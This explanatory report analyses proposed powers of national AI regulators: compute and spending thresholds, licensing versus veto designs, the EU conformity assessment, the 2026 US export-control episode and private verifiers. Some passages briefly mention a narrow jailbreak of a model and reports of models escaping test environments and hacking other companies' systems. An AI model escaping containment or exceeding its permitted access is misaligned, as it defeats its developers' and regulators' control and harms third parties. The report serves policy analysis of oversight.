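# Proposed duties and powers of national AI regulators: certification, escrow deposits and accident investigation

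## What a national AI regulator would do, and what exists now

A national AI regulator is a public body with legal power over the companies that build or deploy artificial intelligence. Existing agencies already deal with AI in their own fields. For example, a medicines agency reviews diagnostic software, and a bank supervisor looks at lending algorithms. A dedicated AI regulator, by contrast, has overseeing AI developers or deployers as its main legal task. Proposals for such a body usually target either frontier developers or high-risk systems. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and laws tend to identify them by computing power, revenue or spending. High-risk systems are AI products, such as software that screens job applicants, that a law singles out because their failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights.

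### The powers in order

A company with a new model would meet the regulator's possible powers in roughly this sequence:

1. Coverage: a statute draws a line, in computing power or money, and a company that crosses it comes under the law and may have to register.
2. Testing: government examiners, or private firms that the government licenses, measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.
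3. Permission: the regulator grants or refuses a licence, without which the company may not train, release or use the model, or issues a certificate that the model meets a stated standard.
4. Inspection: officials demand test results, records of training data or access to the model itself.
5. Deposit: the company pays money into a protected escrow account before deployment. Victims draw on it if the model does harm, and otherwise the company gets it back.
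6. Incident report: the company tells the regulator when something goes badly wrong, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned).
7. Investigation: officials work out what happened and pass the findings on to other developers.
8. Order: the regulator makes the company change, restrict or withdraw the model.
9. Fine: the company pays for breaking the rules.

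A regulator can have some of these powers without the others. Several places already have reporting duties and fines in law. Few require permission before release, and none of the regimes in the table below requires an escrow deposit.

Much of the list comes from older industries. The permission requirement is modelled on drug regulation, in which a manufacturer runs trials, submits the results to an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration, and may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. Aviation separates certification from accident investigation. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations but no rules, so neither agency investigates its own approvals. Nuclear regulators license the operator of each plant and keep inspectors on site. US law also requires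 reactor owners to carry liability cover, which loosely resembles the AI deposit.

### From a 2023 paper to the bills of 2026

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the proposal its modern form. The white paper lists 24 contributors, some of them then at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It argues that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and the abilities spread quickly. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what companies are doing, and a way to make companies comply. The paper leaves two options open for enforcement: a supervisory authority could punish breaches, or the state could require a licence to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them.

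OpenAI itself argued for licensing that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The milder laws that passed in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in 2026 require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, but none makes developers wait for approval. CSIS found that across the states, the bills that became law copied what companies already did, while the most demanding ones failed.

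Congress has moved more slowly. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, but its sponsors introduced it two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have set federal rules for frontier models and, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, overridden state laws for three years. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the draft would also have written into statute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models.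 A separate Obernolte bill to write CAISI into statute cleared the House Science Committee later that month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

OpenAI had changed its position by then. Its June 2026 blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory but give the government no power to block a release, according to a provision-by-provision review in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

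On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to the broader draft. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, register developers, receive incident reports and license private assessors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*). The under secretary would be close to a dedicated regulator, but developers would not need the under secretary's approval to release a model. Another House bill from the same month would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it judges capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

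None of these federal bills is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Who holds which powers in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in legislating on AI. By CSIS's comparison, its AI Act covers more models, risks and harms than any US state law. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules in each member state, supervise most high-risk systems. EU legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati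 and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

In the United States, the federal government tests models only when companies agree. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a broader voluntary review of unreleased models. In September, advocacy groups were still asking the White House to publish how the review works, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The government can also restrict access to models through export controls, an older and blunter power. CSIS reports that it used them on 12 June 2026 to cut off non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

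New York's law comes closest among the states to creating a full regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, includes a power to make rules and requires large frontier developers to make disclosures. An office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

| Regime | Powers over AI companies | Position in December 2026 |
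|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | National authorities can inspect, order withdrawal and fine; makers must complete a conformity assessment before sale | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US federal government | CAISI tests models by agreement; it cannot compel a test or block a release | Voluntary; the FRONTIER Act is a bill |
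| California, S.B. 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, penalties through the attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports, disclosure to a state office with rulemaking power, fines | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | Published framework, incident reports, compulsory outside audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
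| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The science ministry can investigate, order corrections and fine | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Providers of services that can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration | In force since August 2023 |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute tests models with developers' consent | Founded in 2023 without statutory powers |

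Of the rules in the table, China's comes closest to requiring permission before a general-purpose model is released, but it applies to public-facing services, not to training. The FRONTIER Act would change the American rows if Congress passed it, because it would bar states from imposing new duties like those in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

A country may have an AI law but lack the capacity to use it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international body, rated the readiness of 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most did reasonably well at setting up institutions but worse at verifying what companies do. Fewer than 30% had a stable arrangement for reporting incidents and near misses.

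### Which companies a law would cover

A regulator's other powers all depend on which AI models the law covers, and that is hard to define. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for legal use, and suggested a very high threshold of computing power as a first way to identify the models to regulate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers a company once it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The Act sorts covered companies into tiers by financial criteria, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

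| Tier in the bill | Test | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published safety framework, registration, annual outside audit |
| Very large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

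The sums cover the preceding 36 months and include a company's affiliates, so a laboratory inside a large group cannot avoid a higher tier by keeping separate accounts. A company moves up only if it meets both financial tests. One that raised $15 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no auditor or outside assessor, however capable its model.

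The bill also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds but never lower them, with a review at least every two years. Raising them makes sense if computing keeps getting cheaper, since fixed thresholds would gradually cover ordinary firms. But only a new act of Congress could cover a dangerous model that needs less computing power than today's models. The EU has more flexibility. Its heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the AI Office can designate a model below that threshold.

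A threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers many more models than one of 10²⁶. Drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more above 10²⁵. No Anthropic or Google model is among the three. Outsiders can only estimate computing power from what companies reveal, so the true number above 10²⁶ is probably larger. A regulator would need the companies' own figures to apply the test.

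### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that the law should target companies rather than models. They pointed out that training compute is only a proxy for danger, and is becoming a less reliable one. Soon after Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which also used a 10²⁶ threshold, OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to extra computation while it worked on an answer. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold.

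Compute is also hard to count. The total might or might not include compute used to generate synthetic training data, runs that failed and had to restart, or learning that continues after release. Lawmakers can settle these questions, but different states may settle them differently, and companies have a reason to keep their models just under whatever threshold results.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules about the properties of a single model miss some dangers. A foreign government might steal a badly guarded algorithmic secret, an insider might sabotage the systems that keep a laboratory safe, or two models that are tolerable apart might be dangerous in combination. Officials can approve medicines product by product because a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes riskier through anything its maker does next. A lapse inside a bank, however, can make a safe product risky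 overnight, so officials supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider frontier AI closer to banking, which is a reason not to copy the drug agencies wholesale.

Their sample clause would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is much lower, at $1 billion over three years. But the sample clause ignores revenue, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell.

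A spending threshold can miss models that are cheap to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for about $6 million, although CSIS notes that the full cost of developing it seems to have been much higher. Newsom had made a similar point in his veto message, warning that a law aimed at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". Michigan's H.B. 4668, still a bill, would try to address this by covering models that used more than $5 million of computing, if the developer had also spent more than $100 million on computing across its models over the past 12 months. That would cover a cheap model from a developer that spends heavily overall, but not one from a newcomer.

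Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this drawback in exchange for a short, stable list of companies. They estimate that there are five to ten American frontier companies, few enough for a government short of technical staff to get to know. They also allow for a mixed approach, in which a model-based trigger activates rules that cover the whole company. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, but its weakness is that a company that never trains a model above 10²⁶ operations stays outside the bill, however much it spends.

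## Permission before release: licences, certificates and vetoes

Lawmakers who want officials to have a say in the release of new models can choose among four designs. These differ most clearly in what happens if the regulator does nothing.

| Design | Rule | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The company may not release the model until the regulator approves it | The model stays unreleased |
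| Certificate required for sale | The company may not sell the model without a formal finding that it meets a stated standard | Sale depends on the assessor, which may be an outside body or the company itself |
| Review with a deadline | The company gives the regulator access for a fixed period before release | Release goes ahead when the period ends |
| Power to block | The company releases when it likes, unless the regulator orders it not to | Release goes ahead |

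Suppose a company finishes training a model called Heron on 1 March and wants to sell it from 1 April. The regulator is short of testers and has not examined Heron by then. Under a licence, the company must wait, and it loses a month of sales for every further month of backlog. Under a certificate rule, it can sell on time if the law lets it assess Heron itself, but if the law requires an outside assessor, it must wait its turn with that assessor. Under a 30-day review that began on 1 March, the company can start selling on 1 April even though nobody in government has examined Heron. Under a power to block, the company could have started selling on 2 March.

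Suppose the testers do start on time, and on 20 March they find that Heron gives some help with making a dangerous pathogen, but they cannot tell how much. A licensing regulator can keep Heron off the market by withholding approval while it runs more tests. An assessor can refuse a certificate only if the standard covers pathogens. Officials running a deadline review can warn the company and hope that it holds back. Officials with a power to block can forbid the release, but only if they show that their evidence meets the test in the statute. "Some help" may not be enough, and the company could then release Heron.

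Lawmakers can also combine a deadline review with a power to block. In the US, for example, a drug company may start a human trial 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the certificate design for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. The developer of a very large model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold and must evaluate the model for serious risks, but does not need approval to release it.

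Article 43 of the Act sets out who carries out the conformity assessment that a high-risk system needs before sale:

- For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the maker assesses itself.
- For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the maker may assess itself only if it has fully applied official European standards (or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place). Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved.
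- For AI that forms part of a product with its own EU safety rules, such as a medical device, the maker follows the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

Self-assessment has three steps. The maker checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks the AI system's technical documentation against the rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. If the system passes these checks, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and, for most of the listed uses, enters the system in an EU database. It must keep the declaration for ten years. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, but if the system keeps learning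 after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented at the start do not.

A company can therefore sell software for screening job applicants without any official or outside assessor having seen it. The authorities might check it afterwards. According to the Act's preamble, this approach suits an initial phase because outside assessors have limited experience with AI. The duties have been postponed until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed the delay largely because the European standards were late, and without them makers would have had little to assess their own products against.

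### How US practice came to be called licensing

No US statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. In early 2026 some officials in the Trump administration compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but both the May draft of the executive order and the final version ruled that out.

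The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to build a classified test of how good models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. This review is voluntary on paper, as section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

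Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

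According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and decisions based on technical facts.

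The order of 2 June did not forbid the letter, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The letter's basis in export law is much less certain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited deals with military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter covered all foreign nationals.

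The word "export" raises a deeper problem. US rules treat handing technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export only when the company "releases" the technology or its source code. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a vast number of questions and training their own model on the answers. According to the essay, this reply is unconvincing because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June.

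Commerce soon let Anthropic release the models to certain trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted all the restrictions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. OpenAI had also come under pressure, and on 26 June it confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of users vetted by the government. The company said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that both companies' newest models got nods from the government before their wide release. However, a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)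 reported in July.

Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who is allowed to read it.

The think tank Center for American Progress argues that these steps together created a licensing regime, though none did so alone. Insurance Journal (2026) had reached much the same view by 15 June. The term "licensing" is almost literally accurate for Mythos and Fable between 12 and 30 June, because Anthropic needed a licence and had to deny foreigners access until it got one. The term fits other models more loosely. A developer that ignores the voluntary review breaks no law, but after June it has good reason to fear a similar letter, and it can no longer safely assume that the government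 consents if it hears nothing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In June both companies published frameworks for a statute to settle the matter. Anthropic's would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish summaries of the results and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review them. The government could then block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. The framework lists four such risks, according to Quartz: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. It would leave state laws in place unless Congress passed something at least as strict.

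OpenAI's framework would instead require CAISI to evaluate the model but give it no power to block the release, which could go ahead once a deadline had passed. The framework would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states, an arrangement that Khan says is called "reverse federalism". Anthropic's framework would let officials stop Heron's release if they could prove a catastrophic risk, while under OpenAI's they could only finish their tests and give advice.

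The gap between the companies narrowed in October, when Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

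An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, but the draft's power to block models is narrower. AI that speeds up AI development was one of the four risks in June but is not among the October grounds for blocking a model. Because the harm must also be "imminent", the testers who found on 20 March that Heron gave some help with a pathogen would have trouble showing that more than 50 people were about to be hurt. The jailbreak that Anthropic described in June would have fallen far short of the test.

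*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. That is plausible, since Commerce did not have to meet any threshold like the draft's in June. But courts may strike down the powers Commerce used then, in which case a narrower power that they uphold could be worth more.

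### The bills of late 2026

By the first week of December, Congress had stronger bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would go further.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What a developer would need | If officials do nothing |
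|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Announced on 3 December | Approval before release | No release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft, released on 2 December | A model that meets government safety standards | Release, provided the model meets the standards |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised version of the July bill | Evaluation by a private verifier, with no binding federal standards | Release |
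| Ban Superintelligence Act (Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Senator Bernie Sanders) | House bill | A permit to work on advanced AI | No development |

The MONITOR Act would create a true licence. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect make the administration's current approach official. A statute could still improve on that approach, because developers would know which models needed approval and whom to ask. Private verifiers would carry out the evaluations, so the regulator would base its approval largely on their results.

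The SAFE AI Act would combine certification with a veto. Models would have to meet government standards, government evaluators would work inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, put the burden on developers, who she said "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used. Her remark appears in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement that the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs issued with the bill's outline.

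The draft would also let CAISI make a company keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, though the secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once. If the president signed the draft into law on the day Heron finished training, the company could release Heron and several successors before the standards applied to any of them.

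The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers before release. Unlike the July version, it would not override stricter state laws. Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner on the original, has not formally signed on to the revision, so SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a sponsor from each party.

The Ban Superintelligence Act would move the decision to before training. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and its secretary would define "advanced" and could revise the definition as the technology changed (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Permit holders would have to give the department access to all their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The company in the example would have needed a permit before training Heron,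 possibly a year or more before there was anything to test. When deciding whether to grant it, the department could have assessed the company's precautions but not the finished model.

An older Senate bill, from 2025, would delay the choice of a licensing design. According to the text on Congress.wiki, officials would first run a testing programme, then send Congress a plan recommending certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the results. This order makes sense if nobody yet knows what to test for before granting a licence, but it too takes time.

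None of these texts is law. The current Congress is about to end, so they matter mainly as drafts for the next one, in which Democrats will have the majority.

### Objections and replies

A licence requirement can delay a good model as easily as a bad one. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned in June that the federal restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese developers a victory. Delays can also reduce safety. Anthropic said that defenders protect their systems every day with the kind of ability shown in the Fable jailbreak. Defenders who relied on Fable had to use something else for 18 days.

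The usual remedy for delay is a deadline, but the Heron example shows that when the regulator is slow, a deadline puts the public at risk instead of making the company wait. US merger law offers a compromise that AI bills could borrow. Merging companies normally wait 30 days, and officials who need longer can extend the wait by asking for more information. This gives the regulator time for hard cases without long delays for the rest, but it works only if the regulator has enough staff to identify the hard cases within a month.

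A second worry is that licensing helps companies that are already large. According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, pressed for the June order to be voluntary because he thought mandatory licensing would amount to regulatory capture by the biggest laboratories. Big firms can afford lawyers and test teams, and their idea of a good test may become the official one. Thresholds partly address this worry. Anthropic's framework would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, so a start-up below both thresholds would not need permission. The problem is greater for a company that is just crossing a threshold and has to compete with rivals who already know the officials.

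However, informal control may favour incumbents even more than a licence would. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI secured the release of their models by negotiating with several agencies, which Axios reported sometimes disagreed with each other. A newcomer without access to the unpublished framework would not have known where to begin. Published criteria and a right of appeal would do more to prevent regulatory capture than calling the system voluntary.

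Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, strengthen the case for requiring permission but also make the requirement harder to enforce. Once the weights are public, no order can recall every copy, so a regulator has to stop a dangerous model before release. But a US licensing requirement would not bind a Chinese laboratory, and Americans could still download its model. An American developer might then face a rule that its closest competitor does not.

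In August, the White House left lower-cost open models out of its voluntary review, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. This spares small developers, but cost is a poor guide to danger, as DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1 suggests. The EU's AI Act instead uses risk, excusing open-source general-purpose models from some of the paperwork unless they are large enough to pose a systemic risk. A licence might also treat open release as a separate step with stricter requirements, so that a developer could sell access to a model through its own servers while officials decided whether the weights should be public.

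Requiring permission before release may come too late, because a company can use a new model for months on its own research before customers see it. During that time, thieves might steal the weights, or the model might act outside its developer's control. Jacobs, arguing for the SAFE AI Act, pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A licence to sell would not stop a model from doing this before it went on sale.

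SAFE would have officials test models before internal use as well, and the Ban Superintelligence Act would require permits even earlier. It is hard to define when internal use starts, because engineers work with a model while it is still in training. Requiring approval for every version would halt research. A workable rule would probably require a check before particular uses, such as giving the model control of the company's research computers.

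The hardest objection to answer is that the tests are not good enough to support a decision either way. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none found a method that broke them generally. Officials still recalled the model over a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic admits that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant, and argues that if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for recall, almost no new model could be released. A licensing test that failed models for one narrow jailbreak would therefore work as a ban, while a much lower standard would give official approval to models that somebody will later break.

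Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that someone already decides whether to release each model, usually the developer, who relies on the same imperfect tests and has money at stake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that AI's high-stakes outputs should rest on verifiable evidence, not on faith in institutions. Poor tests still affect the choice between a licence and a power to block. When results are uncertain, a licence will hold back some harmless models, while a power to block will let some dangerous ones through. Which error is worse depends on the harm. The case for a licence is strong for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because a few months' delay would do less damage. It is weak where the concern is ordinary software flaws that other public models can already find.

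## Who does the testing: government examiners or licensed private verifiers

Any decision about releasing a model depends on how well it was tested. The testers who found that Heron gave some help with a pathogen needed skill, access to the model and enough independence to report bad news. US bills propose either sending government examiners into the company or licensing private firms, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and requiring developers to hire them. Neither is federal law as of December 2026. CAISI tests models only when companies agree, and Illinois's compulsory outside audits do not begin until 2028.

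### Examiners inside the company

The draft SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs first outlined on 19 November 2026, would put government examiners inside the companies.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the second half of 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes in more detail how examiners could work. The blueprint, which is not a bill, would cover any developer that trains a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it has no revenue test.

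Some of ARI's examiners would work in evaluation teams, testing each model against federal safety standards and the danger thresholds in the developer's own published framework. Others would work in a separate oversight team that examines how the company behaves, much like the Federal Reserve's standing teams of supervisors for the largest banks. If Heron crossed its maker's threshold for biological risk and nobody at the company reacted, the evaluation team would discover this by testing Heron. If the company had skipped its biology tests, the oversight team would find the gap in its records.

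Most examinations would follow a schedule, but an incident report or a whistleblower could trigger an extra one. If examiners saw an imminent danger that neither the standards nor the company's framework covered, they would have to report it immediately.

Government testing is easier because there are so few companies to examine. Khan points out that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. Officials can also use classified knowledge about weapons, which private testers would need security clearances to see. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also favours a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

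Government examiners can still fail. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that Fed supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Examiners who spend years with one company may also become too friendly with its staff, or hope for a job there. ARI would rotate the teams and restrict staff moves between the teams and the companies they examine.

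### How a licensed verifier would work

The FRONTIER Act would use IVOs, but only for its top tier of very large developers. The July 2026 text before the U.S. House of Representatives lays down this procedure:

1. A firm applies to the under secretary for AI security for a licence, with a plan that sets out its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The under secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the firm is independent of the AI industry.
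2. The developer chooses a licensed IVO and hires it.
3. The IVO assesses the company on a continuing basis, including the company's internal use of its models. The developer must give it the records, systems and staff time it reasonably needs.
4. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The report identifies weaknesses and recommends fixes.
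5. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.
7. If the IVO later decides that its earlier findings no longer hold, it must file a new report within seven days.

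If Heron's maker received a report on 1 June, it would have to answer by 15 June, and the public would see a redacted version by 1 July. Heron might have gone on sale months earlier, because assessments are scheduled by calendar date rather than by model release. The under secretary can order an extra assessment after a big change to a model or a serious incident.

The process is faster when danger is imminent. If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The secretary can then consider an emergency order. Because the 72 hours start at the IVO's determination rather than at the first worrying test, an IVO that was unsure how much Heron helped with the pathogen could keep testing for weeks before the deadline applied.

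The bill also requires IVOs to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. For Heron, that could mean weighing faster medical research against a small chance of an epidemic, and the bill gives no numbers for doing so. Companies in the middle tier face a simpler check, in which an auditor confirms each year that the company followed its own framework. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the auditor to a professor who glances at an essay to see that it is complete and on topic.

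The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have to hire an IVO within a year after the first one with room for a client gets its licence, so the duty to hire would never begin if no firm qualified.

Representative Trahan's revised version keeps private verifiers. It would also leave stricter state laws in force, so a developer might have to satisfy state auditors as well as its private verifier.

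Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, also called in August for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Containment matters for both government examiners and private verifiers, because a dangerous model can do damage during the test.

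### The case for private verifiers

In April 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which, as King summarises it, the government sets the objectives and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of meeting them. For example, officials might decide that a model must not give an amateur significant help in making a pathogen. One verifier might measure this with written questions and another with supervised laboratory trials. If the trials predicted danger better, the first verifier would have to improve its method or lose its licence.

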